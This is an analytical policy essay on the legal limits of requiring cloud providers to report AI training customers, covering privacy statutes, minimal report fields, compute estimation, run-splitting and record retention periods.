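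Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine is left. According to TeachPrivacy (2026), a privacy-law blog, the Supreme Court is shrinking the doctrine until it rarely applies. In the Court's full opinion, Justice Alito, dissenting, asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases. But Fallon (2026) points to a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Such searches are surely more revealing than most cloud invoices.

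### Are compute reports more like bank records or location histories?

The government would argue that cloud providers' customer records are like bank records. A provider is a party to the rental and writes the invoice, and the customer gives it a name and card number to open the account. People also don't need to rent 60,000 chips to take part in modern life. A report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP resembles a report on cash transactions above $10,000, because it covers rare, large commercial transactions and asks for specific facts. Most customers of that size are companies, and the Supreme Court has long given companies less privacy from regulators than it gives individuals.

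A customer challenging the draft rule would point to the log it requires of every login, with IP address and time. Like phone records, the log accumulates automatically and lets officials trace years of past activity by someone they had no reason to suspect when it was recorded. Google's location histories drew partly on IP addresses. A programmer who needs a cloud account for work has little more choice about creating these records than a phone user has. After *Chatrie*, the government would struggle to defend the demand by saying that it wanted only a few hours of entries.

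The comparison is imperfect because an IP address often reveals only a city or an employer's network, and several federal appeals courts continued to treat IP addresses as ordinary business records after *Carpenter*. I think courts would probably treat identity, billing and the size of a run like bank records, and a customer's code and data like the customer's own papers. They could rule either way on the login log, so a government that left it out would avoid much of the constitutional risk.

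### The Stored Communications Act

For routine reports, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. The Act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which it calls remote computing services. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, observe that this definition very closely matches the draft rule's definition of IaaS. Litt was the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Salgado ran Google's law-enforcement and security work.

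A provider that the Act covers may not give customer records to an American government body unless the customer consents, a narrow exception applies, or officials use the right legal process. The process depends on the record:

| Type of record | Examples | Process normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber information | Name, address, payment details, session times, type of service | Subpoena |
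| Other customer records | Detailed usage logs, network traffic records | Court order, based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| Content | Code, training data, trained models | Warrant |

It is unclear whether the government can subpoena some compute records or needs a court order. The number of chips a customer rented might count as part of the "type of service", but a cautious provider could insist on a court order. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, thinks the draft rule's login records may also require a court order. The government could reply that the Act lets it subpoena session times and any "temporarily assigned network address".

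A trained model fits well within the Stored Communications Act's category of content, because the 1986 law covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent. WilmerHale says the statute already requires a warrant for stored content. The statute protects content held by remote computing services slightly less, since it also allows the government to use a subpoena or court order if the customer gets notice. But large providers have generally insisted on warrants since a federal appeals court required one for email in 2010.

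The Act restricts disclosure but not record-keeping, so CDT cites it against the draft's training reports but not against the customer files. SIIA (2024), a trade body for software companies, and the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* make the same objection.

### Can emergency powers override the Act?

The Commerce Department's best argument is that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for its draft, expressly lets the President require anyone to report "complete information" about transactions the statute covers. A training report could be one of the reports the statute allows the President to require.

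Salgado and Litt reply that a regulation or executive order can't supersede a statute, and that IEEPA's general terms don't override the later and more specific Stored Communications Act. Congress added an exception for emergencies but limited it to threats of death or serious physical injury. It could have included emergencies declared by the President. I find this persuasive. The draft doesn't mention the conflict, so the Department has yet to explain why it disagrees.

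IEEPA might still support individual demands. The Stored Communications Act allows administrative subpoenas that a federal statute authorizes, and the Treasury's sanctions office already uses IEEPA's reporting clause to ask companies about particular transactions. CDT adds that investigators of terrorism or foreign spying can use a national security letter, which doesn't require a judge's approval. But a subpoena about one customer is very different from a regulation that makes every provider report every qualifying customer.

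If the Department went ahead, the draft rule would penalize providers that did not disclose the data, but customers could sue providers that knowingly made an unlawful disclosure.

The government could avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act in several ways. It could make developers report their own training runs, as the September 2024 proposal would have done, because the Act doesn't restrict what customers disclose about themselves. This works better for American developers than for foreign ones, whom the US government can't easily punish. Providers could also write consent into their contracts, although a court might doubt consent that a regulation forces every provider to demand. A company that leases one data center to one developer may not be serving "the public", in which case the Act wouldn't apply. Congress could also add an exception to the Act.

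The conflict is smaller under the November 2026 export rule because a customer who wants the service has good reason to consent to being named in a license application.

### After the data reaches the government

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how federal agencies handle records about individuals. An agency must publish a description of each set of records, let people see and correct their own, and get written consent before disclosing them, subject to a long list of exceptions. One exception allows disclosure for any "routine use" that the agency has announced and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records.

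The Act protects only American citizens and permanent residents, and only when the agency retrieves files by a person's name or number, so it excludes most of the people the draft rule targets. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 gives some of the same rights to citizens of certain allied countries, including most of the EU. But it covers only records sent from those countries to particular American agencies for use in fighting crime, so it would not cover a routine training report from a provider in Virginia.

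Export filings have stronger protection against publication. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must withhold license applications, required reports and related information from the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. This requirement would cover what a data center files under the November rule. It doesn't stop officials from sharing the information within the government, and congressional committees can obtain it on request.

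The draft cloud rule is based on a different statute, so its training reports wouldn't get that protection. The rule would be added to regulations whose general provisions appear to restrict public release but allow sharing with other agencies and with allied governments for national security.

Two broader laws would also apply. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Companies can't sue under it directly, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. A list of a developer's chip orders should usually qualify for the exemption if the developer keeps it private. The exemption lets an agency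 withhold a document but doesn't itself require it to, so companies also need the Trade Secrets Act.

### Two customers compared

Suppose a Kenyan-owned startup in Nairobi and an American-owned company in Ohio each rent 5,000 chips from the same American provider. The Commerce Department then obtains a report on each company, including its founder's home address and the size and dates of its training run.

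| Law | Startup in Nairobi | Company in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Doubtful without substantial ties to the United States | Applies, but weakly to the provider's own records |
| Stored Communications Act | Limits what the provider may disclose | Same |
| Privacy Act | Protects neither the startup nor its founder | Protects the founder if the file is under her name, but not the company |
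| Export Control Reform Act | Keeps export filings from the public | Same |
| Trade Secrets Act and FOIA exemption | Limit publication of business secrets | Same |

The first row is uncertain because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects a foreigner's data on a server in Virginia. The Court held in 1990 that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents, but data stored in the United States is a different situation. The Stored Communications Act is more reliable for the startup, since a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it protects foreigners too. However, intelligence agencies face fewer legal obstacles when collecting foreigners' communications than Americans'.

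Neither customer has a right to know that the report exists. The Stored Communications Act doesn't require officials to notify a customer when they obtain records other than content. If a journalist requests the report under FOIA, the government would normally notify the provider that submitted it, and the provider might not tell the customer. Neither company can use the Privacy Act to see the report or correct a wrong figure, though the Ohio founder might be able to correct her own address. None of the laws in the table would clearly stop the Department from using either report for an unrelated purpose, such as trade negotiations.

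### No general duty to minimize

No federal law limits cloud companies to collecting only the data they need for a stated purpose. CDT noted that very few documents, mainly passports and green cards, prove that someone is a "U.S. person", because foreign visitors can also get driver's licenses. It asked the Commerce Department to require providers to destroy these documents promptly after checking them, since many would otherwise keep copies in case of an audit. California requires businesses to limit the personal data they collect from its residents, but its law lets them comply with federal law.

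The government's own duties are nearly as limited. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may keep only information about a person that is "relevant and necessary" to a lawful purpose. This is close to data minimization, but it doesn't protect companies or most foreigners, and agencies can exempt many law-enforcement and classified files. The broader Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies to persuade the White House budget office that it needs the information and will use it. That review also covers reports about foreigners, but it is mainly meant to save respondents time and money, and courts can't review the office's decision to approve a form.

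Under the bank regulations that the Supreme Court examined in 1974, another agency could get a cash report only if its head asked in writing, identified the investigation and explained the need. The draft cloud rule also has no equivalent conditions for sharing training reports between agencies.

The Stored Communications Act also has a large gap. It restricts what a provider can give American government bodies, but lets the provider share customer records other than content with private companies and foreign governments. A data broker could buy a list of large compute customers and sell it to a federal agency, and the Act wouldn't require the agency to get a subpoena.

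## What is the smallest report that would still serve its purpose?

American law does little to make agencies collect less, so the list of fields in a reporting rule largely determines how much the government learns about customers. One way to shorten the list is to identify the decision an official has to make and remove any field that couldn't change it.

Asking for the smallest report that would still serve its purpose is stricter than asking whether a field might be useful, since almost any fact about a customer might be useful to someone. A provider can keep facts that matter only in unusual cases and hand them over when such a case arises.

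### Which decisions need which fields?

For export controls, the main decision is whether a data center needs a license to serve a customer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, that depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters and whether the computing power supplied exceeds the threshold. Officials also need the customer's name to check it against lists of restricted companies. Individual shareholders matter only if the parent is in doubt. The length of the rental doesn't matter, because the threshold measures speed. Officials do need to know how the customer uses the chips if the customer relies on the exception for recommender systems.

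An official watching for very large training runs has to decide whether and how soon to contact a developer. That decision requires the developer's name, the rough size of the run and its dates. The customer's own statement about whether it is training a model also helps, even though it could be false, because without it the official would have to call every company that runs a popular chatbot.

The 2024 draft cloud rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security would put much more in the training report. It lists a credit card number among the payment details, although a developer is unlikely to pay by card for a run of 10^26 operations, which would cost nearly $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. It also lists logins. If 100 engineers each logged in five times a day, a 30-day run could add 15,000 entries to the report, and none of them would help an official decide whether to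 call the company. The draft's questions about security and past thefts are more relevant, since officials might urge a developer with weak defenses to improve them before training finishes. But officials should ask the developer these questions, because the provider usually doesn't know the answers.

Someone tracing a cyberattack starts with a server's address and a time, and has to decide whom to pursue or warn. The information they need is in the records of one account among a great many, and usually nobody knows which account until after the attack. Routine reports on customers would therefore help very little, and this purpose can be served without them. The provider needs to keep records of who rented which address, as well as payment and login records that might connect one false identity to another, and to hand them over in response to a legal order.

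In the table, "report" means the provider sends the field routinely or, for export controls, includes it in a license application. "On request" means the provider keeps the field and discloses it for a stated reason.

| Field | Export controls | Very large training runs | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name | Report | Report | On request |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent | Report | Report | No |
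| Individual owners | On request, if the parent is unclear | On request, if the parent is unclear | On request |
| Work contact | No | Report | On request |
| Payment details | On request | On request | On request |
| Login addresses and times | On request | No | On request |
| Addresses of rented servers | No | No | On request |
| Number and type of chips | Report | On request | No |
| Rental dates | On request | Report | On request |
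| Estimated total operations | No | Report | No |
| Customer's stated use | Report, if it claims an exception | Report | No |
| Security practices and past thefts | No | Ask the developer | No |
| Code, data and models | No | No | With a warrant |

Several fields are in the table only to check others. A payment record, for example, may show an export officer that a company lied about where its parent is, even though the record doesn't give the parent's location.

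The test works only if the purpose is narrow. The draft rule would let officials ask follow-up questions about anything that raises national security concerns, and with a purpose that broad, every field in the table could affect some decision. Putting the word "training" in a rule's title doesn't narrow that purpose. Lawmakers would have to write down what officials may do with a report before anyone could say which fields officials need.

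### Estimating a run from the bill

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with one formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% of it. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

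10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million ÷ 720 hours ≈ 96,000 chips for 30 days

The 10^26 figure, from the revoked executive order, is only an illustration here. The formula also shows that Heim and colleagues overestimated the hardware needed for a run of that size. Their 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at the 34% utilization they assumed, would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 would be enough. At the same utilization, the 760 H100s that reach the export rule's threshold would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, rather than 19.

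The provider knows the chips and hours from its bill and the peak speed from the manufacturer's published figures, but it has to guess the utilization. At 30%, the same run takes 93 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. The bill also doesn't show which number format the customer used. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would cut the original 69 million chip-hours to 35 million.

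Heim and colleagues describe a method that would give a more precise estimate, in which the provider measures how busy the chips are or how much data they move. The provider would have to collect more detailed records on the customer. If Egan and Heim are right that most customers use either far less than a frontier threshold or clearly more, the extra precision would rarely change a decision. A provider could take these measurements only for customers near the threshold.

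The bill also can't show how a customer divided its computing among several jobs. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments, so their total use may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer that rented enough chips for 10^26 operations might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. A report based on billing should describe its figure as a maximum, or officials will think some models are larger than they are.

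Providers should usually know about a large run before it starts, since orders of this size normally go through a sales team. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours in this example.

### One run, four providers

Now suppose the developer splits the same run equally among four providers. Each supplies about 17 million chip-hours, equivalent to 24,000 chips for 30 days, and sees only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so none of them reports the run. The government would not learn of it even if all four kept perfect records and obeyed the rule.

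The best argument for wider collection is that a customer can split its computing among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. More detailed records at any one provider wouldn't reveal the customer's total, so someone has to combine information from different providers about customers who are below the threshold.

Developers prefer to train on one large cluster because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between data centers are much slower than those inside them. But a developer could still split a run between providers by using them in turn, training for a while at the first and then copying the partly trained model to the second.

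Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, partly to catch this. If each provider in turn supplied 96,000 chips for about a week, each would see a customer computing fast enough to reach 10^26 in a month, and a report triggered by that rate would expose the run. No report would be triggered if the developer rented 24,000 chips from each provider, either at the same time or one after another over four months, because the rate at each would also be a quarter of the trigger.

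Lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 would catch the four-way split, but a developer could evade it by adding a fifth provider. It would also catch customers who aren't training anything large. A company that uses 2,000 chips to answer its own customers' questions accumulates more than 17 million chip-hours in a year. Counting only the latest 90 days would exclude this company, but a patient developer could spread its run over a longer period. Egan and Heim warn that a threshold low enough to cover all AI models would capture too much information to be useful. A moderate reduction is easier to defend, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of chips, and a developer will eventually run out of providers to split its training across.

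Reports on linked accounts would deal with a different kind of splitting. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that banks must add up a customer's cash transactions for the day, across accounts and branches, when deciding whether to report them. A cloud provider could similarly add up usage across all accounts with the same ultimate parent. It would then detect a run split among four subsidiaries on its own machines, but would miss a run that one company split among four providers.

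The November export rule has the same gap because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it combines only linked data centers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at each one, despite renting 2,800 in total.

The provider could also ask the customer whether other providers are involved in the run. A developer that wants to hide the run will lie, but prosecutors could then charge it for the lie. Congress gave prosecutors a similar option in banking when it made structuring a crime in itself. The provider could also check the answer against the traffic entering and leaving its cluster, which Heim and colleagues say it already measures and sometimes bills for. Large, regular transfers to another company's data center would suggest that the developer is using both for the same model. But if the developer used the providers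 one after another, the provider might see only one large transfer at the beginning and one at the end.

Coded identifiers would let a central office total a customer's chip-hours across providers without seeing every customer's name. Each provider would send the office each customer's code and chip-hours, and the office would ask for a name only if the total for a code passed the threshold. All the providers would have to produce the same code for the same company, perhaps from its parent's registration number. But anyone who knew the method could run every registration number through it and look up the matches, so a simple code would protect customers poorly. Cryptographic matching could protect them better. Neither approach would connect four shell companies with different parents on paper, so someone would have to find out who controls them.

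Detecting split orders mainly requires data about more customers rather than more data about each one. To recognize that four orders belong together, an official needs the customers' ultimate parent company and the size and date of each order. Home addresses and login times would add almost nothing. Owners' names would help if a developer used shell companies, but a provider could look into ownership when it can't identify a parent, without reporting owners for every customer. Short notices about 200 companies could easily reveal less information than full files on 20.

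### Many small sites

Spreading a run over 100 sites would make it much harder to detect. Each site would need about 960 chips for 30 days and would perform 10^24 operations, 1% of the total. To catch this, a government would have to set the threshold so low that any company with 1,000 busy chips would reach it in a month.

Slow connections used to make it impractical to split a training run across sites, but newer training methods need far less communication. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described one called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. A developer would still have to sign contracts for all the sites and handle their failures, and might need more total compute to get an equally good model.

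If cloud companies own the sites, adding up reports by ultimate parent could still reveal the run, provided the threshold for notices is low enough. The export rule suits this case better because its threshold is only 760 H100s. A Chinese customer would exceed that at each of the 100 sites, but not if the run were split across 200. If the developer owns the machines, no cloud company has a customer to report, so adding fields to the form would not help. Records of who bought the chips and the developer's own filings would be more useful.

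### What bank reports show about collecting too much

Banks have decades of experience with broad reporting rules. In the 2025 fiscal year, financial firms filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

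The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, searched bank reports in 94% of its cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations it opened that year began with one. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, or about 10% and 1% of all new investigations. Because there were 21.5 million cash reports and less than a quarter as many suspicious activity reports, a report that a bank had chosen for a reason was far more likely to start a case.

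The FBI figures support the same conclusion. About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of the total, named someone under investigation in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists. The rest weren't necessarily useless, because many other agencies use the reports and one may become valuable years later. In a FinCEN survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful.

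In 2024, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that law enforcement had looked at only around 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The $10,000 threshold has stayed the same since the 1970s, and the office estimated that adjusting it for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. A fixed compute threshold could cause the same problem, because more companies will reach it as chips become cheaper.

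The economist Előd Takáts built a model of how too many reports can hide the important ones. In it, a bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal but can't be sure, and the government has limited time to investigate. If the bank reports only the transactions it finds most suspicious, investigators can use its choice to decide where to look. If it faces a large fine whenever it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, it starts reporting weaker suspicions too. In the extreme case, it reports everything, and investigators can't tell which transactions the bank found suspicious. They are then no better at finding the criminals than if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts suggested smaller fines, and a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing weak ones.

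The history of American bank reporting fits the first part of the model. Egan and Heim write that regulators barely enforced the rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in filings. The draft cloud rule's one-sided penalties would create similar incentives, and its phrase "could result" is broad enough that a cautious company could report too much.

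The comparison with banks is weaker for very large training runs. There are so few of them that an official could read every report, even if providers sent ten times too many. The official could also sort the reports by the size of the run, while banks' reports of suspicious activity have no such obvious order. Over-reporting can also obscure a bank's judgment about what is suspicious, but a provider that reports every run above a fixed number of chip-hours makes no such judgment.

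The industry's structure should help as well. Ten firms filed about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, even though hundreds of thousands of businesses file reports with the bureau. Large AI clusters probably belong to even fewer firms, so a regulator could settle unclear cases with each provider directly instead of relying on fines. Missing a report may also do more harm in AI than in banking, where one overlooked transfer is seldom a disaster. Someone who believes that a single training run could be catastrophic will reasonably accept many unnecessary reports to avoid missing it.

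Over-reporting is therefore a strong objection to sending the government files on every foreign cloud customer, but a fairly weak one to lowering the training-notice threshold from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25.

### Should governments log all large-scale use?

Some proposals go much further than a notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) would let governments stop training runs above a set size. It also proposes tracking chips, components and users from the factory onward, keeping a global registry of computing hardware, checking customers' identities and auditing logs of how much computing they use. The paper acknowledges that the political will and some of the technology don't exist yet.

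The case for wide collection follows from the goal of preventing any training run above a limit. A government that only wants to know who is working at the frontier can miss a run and learn about it later. If it wants to prevent every run above the limit, one hidden run is a failure, and it has to decide whether to block a run before the training finishes. Cloud reports can miss runs that are split up or done on privately owned hardware, and these gaps are much more serious when the goal is prevention.

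But the parts of this scheme differ greatly in how much they reveal about customers. A registry of chips would list serial numbers, owners and locations, with hardly any personal data. It would cover machines that developers own themselves and could reveal that 50,000 chips had gone missing. A log of all large-scale use would reveal when each company trained its models and how busy its services were, but not that the chips were missing. Governments could therefore adopt the registry without the log.

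A log would also probably grow. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so they would lower the threshold over time. A log that began with a handful of developers could include hundreds of ordinary companies a few years later. Egan and Heim also want regular reviews, but they point out that the threshold could rise if society became better at managing the risks.

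At the other extreme, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would expose the fewest customers, but the provider would have to decide what looks suspicious, as banks do, and could face the same pressure to report too much. It would also have a commercial reason to report too little, since a frontier developer may be one of its largest customers or part of the same company. A notice triggered by size would cover more law-abiding developers but leave less to the provider's discretion.

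Logging all use is hard to justify while large training runs remain legal and governments mainly want to know about them. A cap on training would change this, because inspectors would need evidence that nobody had exceeded it.

### A report in stages

The draft cloud rule already has a first report and a follow-up, but the first report contains nearly everything and the follow-up has no clear limit. A smaller version could work as follows, using illustrative numbers.

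| Stage | What triggers it | What the provider sends |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A customer group reaches half the notice level | Nothing, but the provider confirms who the ultimate parent is |
| Notice | The group orders or uses enough for 2.5 × 10^25 operations within 90 days | Customer, ultimate parent and its headquarters, a work contact, estimated maximum operations, dates, stated use, and any other providers involved |
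| Detail | An official gives a written reason connected to the notice | Only the fields that bear on the reason, such as chip types, weekly hours or individual owners |
| Content | A court issues a warrant | The code, data or model that the warrant describes |

If a developer split a run of 10^26 operations among four providers over 30 days, officials would receive four short notices that named the same parent and together added up to the full run. If the developer had described its work as several small projects, officials could cite that discrepancy to justify asking each provider for the number of chips in use each week. A constant 24,000 at each provider would be consistent with either one shared run or four separate runs, so officials would then have to question the developer. The providers would not need to hand over login logs or credit card numbers.

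Banking has a precedent for the third stage. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators who reasonably suspect someone of terrorism or money laundering, based on credible evidence, can ask financial institutions whether they have accounts or transactions for that person. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Officials who suspected a developer of splitting a run could ask every large provider whether it served that company, and for how many chip-hours. Each provider would search its own records, and those without a match would send nothing about their customers.

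Voluntary sharing among providers would probably be a weaker safeguard. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism under section 314(b) of the same act. Yet only about 65,000 of the year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or 1.4%, mentioned such an exchange.

A developer that used five providers would still avoid the notice, because each would see only 2 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would force the developer to use more than ten providers, but it would also cover any company that kept about 3,200 chips busy for 90 days, including many that only run finished models. That may be acceptable because the notice contains so little, but it would be much harder to accept if each of those companies also had to send the government its owners' home addresses and a record of every login.

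## How long should the records be kept?

A short form limits what a government learns from each report, but the retention period determines how many reports it holds at once. Suppose providers send an agency 20,000 reports a year, an invented figure. Once the agency has run the system long enough for deletions to match arrivals:

reports on file = reports per year × years kept

20,000 × 2 = 40,000

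20,000 × 10 = 200,000

A hacker who copied the whole archive would get five times as many reports under the ten-year rule as under the two-year rule, though many would concern the same customers. Reports can also stay on file much longer than the stated period. If that period starts only when a customer closes its account, and the average account stays open for three years after a report, a two-year rule keeps the average report for five years. At 20,000 reports a year, that leaves 100,000 on file.

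### Late cases and old files

The main reason to keep records is that investigations often start late. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) reviewed the telephone and internet rules that the EU's Court of Justice later annulled. Investigators told the Commission that complex financial crimes often come to light only after several months. They also tend to request internet records late in a case, once they have a name from phone records, and a request to another country can add months. All three delays could affect an export-control case involving a shell company and a foreign data center. González Vidal and Mildebrath report a 2025 warning from the EU's police and justice agencies that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive.

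A training run can last for months, and the developer may release the model months after that. An official who becomes worried about a model when it is released may need to ask about a compute order placed a year earlier.

Limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a case, also matter. In April 2024, Congress extended the deadline for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act from five years to ten. The draft cloud rule relies on that statute but requires providers to keep customer files for only two years. The government could therefore bring a case up to eight years after a provider was free to delete the customer's file.

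The most obvious reason to delete records is the risk of a breach. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, proposed that these companies verify customers' identities to stop illegal automated calls. CDT and EPIC (2026) objected to making thousands of companies, some of them small, keep government IDs for years after customers leave. They pointed to a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the Social Security and driver's license numbers of about 77 million people, and a 2024 breach at AT&T that exposed the call and text records of roughly 110 million subscribers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) adds that long retention increases the damage a dishonest employee or a careless contractor can do.

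People also find new uses for old records. In the notice proposing the checks, the FCC (2026) asked whether the same customer information could help investigators of trafficking, fraud, espionage and influence operations. A customer who gave a telephone company an ID number to help stop robocalls didn't agree to these uses, though they may all be worthwhile.

### Periods in finance, sanctions and telephony

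| Records | Period | When the clock starts | Floor or ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank identification records | 5 years | When the account closes, for identity details; when the bank makes the record, for how it verified them | Floor |
| European anti-money-laundering records | 5 years, with up to 5 more if national law allows | When the business relationship ends, or on the date of a one-off transaction | Both |
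| US sanctions records | 10 years, up from 5 before March 2025 | On the date of the transaction, or when the holder unblocks frozen property | Floor |
| FCC proposal for voice providers | 4 years | When the customer relationship ends | Floor |

The draft cloud rule, the American export regulations and India's CERT-In directions also set minimum retention periods. Of the four regimes in the table, only the European one generally requires companies to delete personal data when the retention period ends. Whether the law should set minimum or maximum periods is now disputed within the EU too. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, some governments want any new EU law on communications data to set minimum periods, so that they can keep longer national ones.

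A company subject to both American sanctions law and European anti-money-laundering law may have to keep a record for ten years and delete it after five. *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), the rule in which the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) finalized the ten-year period, includes a comment raising this problem. OFAC replied that it considers conflicts between laws when it assesses an apparent violation. This may reduce the penalty, but the company would still have to break one of the laws. A compute provider with European customers would face the same problem if Commerce copied the ten-year period into a final cloud rule.

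OFAC and the FCC both set their retention periods to match limitation periods, which are the deadlines for bringing a case. The FCC explained that investigators need time to act before the deadline. This is reasonable, but most investigators ask for records much sooner. OFAC doubled its retention period because Congress had doubled the deadline, and its final rule gives no figures on how often investigators had lacked older records.

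The FCC's proposal would also make companies keep records past the agency's own four-year limitation period. Suppose a customer makes an illegal call in the first year of a ten-year relationship. The limitation period for that call ends around the fifth year, but the company would have to keep the customer's file until the fourteenth. OFAC's retention period starts with the transaction, so it follows the limitation period more closely. The FCC took comments on its proposal until July 27, 2026 (Quirk, 2026, *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding*).

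### How old are the records that investigators request?

Nobody appears to have published figures on the age of the cloud records that investigators request, so the best evidence comes from telephone and internet companies. For 2008, nine EU countries gave the European Commission a breakdown by type of data:

| Age at the time of the request | Landline | Mobile | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
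| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Opponents of long retention can reasonably cite the last column, since 86% of requests were for data less than six months old. But cloud login records are more like the internet data, and a quarter of requests for internet data were for data more than six months old.

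The figures also have serious weaknesses. Britain made about two thirds of the nine countries' requests, so the totals mostly reflect British policing. Several of the countries required companies to keep data for a year or less, and investigators can't get data that companies have deleted. Poland, which required two years, wasn't among the nine. In 2009, 9.5% of Polish requests were for data more than a year old. Requests for data aged 21 to 24 months were more than double those for data aged 18 to 21 months, perhaps because some investigators asked for everything that was left. Poland's police also had to send the same request to each main mobile company, which inflates the country's total.

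Some of the national statistics also look unreliable. In 2008, half of Ireland's requests for internet data were for data 9 to 12 months old, and in 2009 none were. A change that large probably reflects how officials counted the requests.

Australia publishes newer figures. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* covers 314,014 authorizations for access to telephone and internet records. The age of the data varied enormously between agencies:

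| Agency | Authorizations | Data under 3 months old | Data over 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Police | 135,516 | 93% | 0.4% |
| Australian Federal Police | 13,063 | 38% | 6% |
| Competition regulator (ACCC) | 59 | 25% | 46% |
| New South Wales anti-corruption commission | 330 | 28% | 52% |
| All agencies | 314,014 | 87% | 1.4% |

The 87% overstates the demand for recent data, because the department counts a check of who currently holds a phone number as a request for data zero months old. Many of these checks are routine steps at the start of a case. Australian law generally requires companies to keep the data for only two years, so requests for older data depend partly on what companies have kept beyond that.

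For compute reporting, I think the differences between agencies matter more than the overall average. An investigator tracing hidden ownership behind a chip rental has more in common with a competition regulator than with a state police officer looking up a phone number. The numbers for the specialized agencies are small, but they suggest that a retention period based on ordinary police work could fail in the cases an export rule is meant to address.

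All these figures count requests, so they are weak evidence of whether the data helped. Finland told the Commission that retained data was "important" or "essential" in 56% of 3,405 requests, but it didn't break this down by the age of the data. Most EU governments said older data could be crucial even though investigators rarely asked for it. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, digital-rights groups answer that there is too little evidence that retention laws improve results at all.

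### Starting the clock

A retention limit needs a starting event that will certainly happen. The end of the customer relationship is a poor choice for large AI developers, which may rent from the same provider for decades. The end of the training run works better for a training report, and the date of each entry works better for a login log.

Starting the retention period too early causes a different problem. If a provider deletes each usage record six months after making it, and a run lasts from January to June, the provider will start deleting records just as the run finishes. An official who asked about the run in September would get only half of the records. For records that make sense only together, the retention period should start when the run ends.

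Providers can delete some records almost immediately, such as the scan of a passport they have already checked and described. American bank rules work similarly, requiring banks to keep a description of the document for only five years after making it, even if the customer stays longer.

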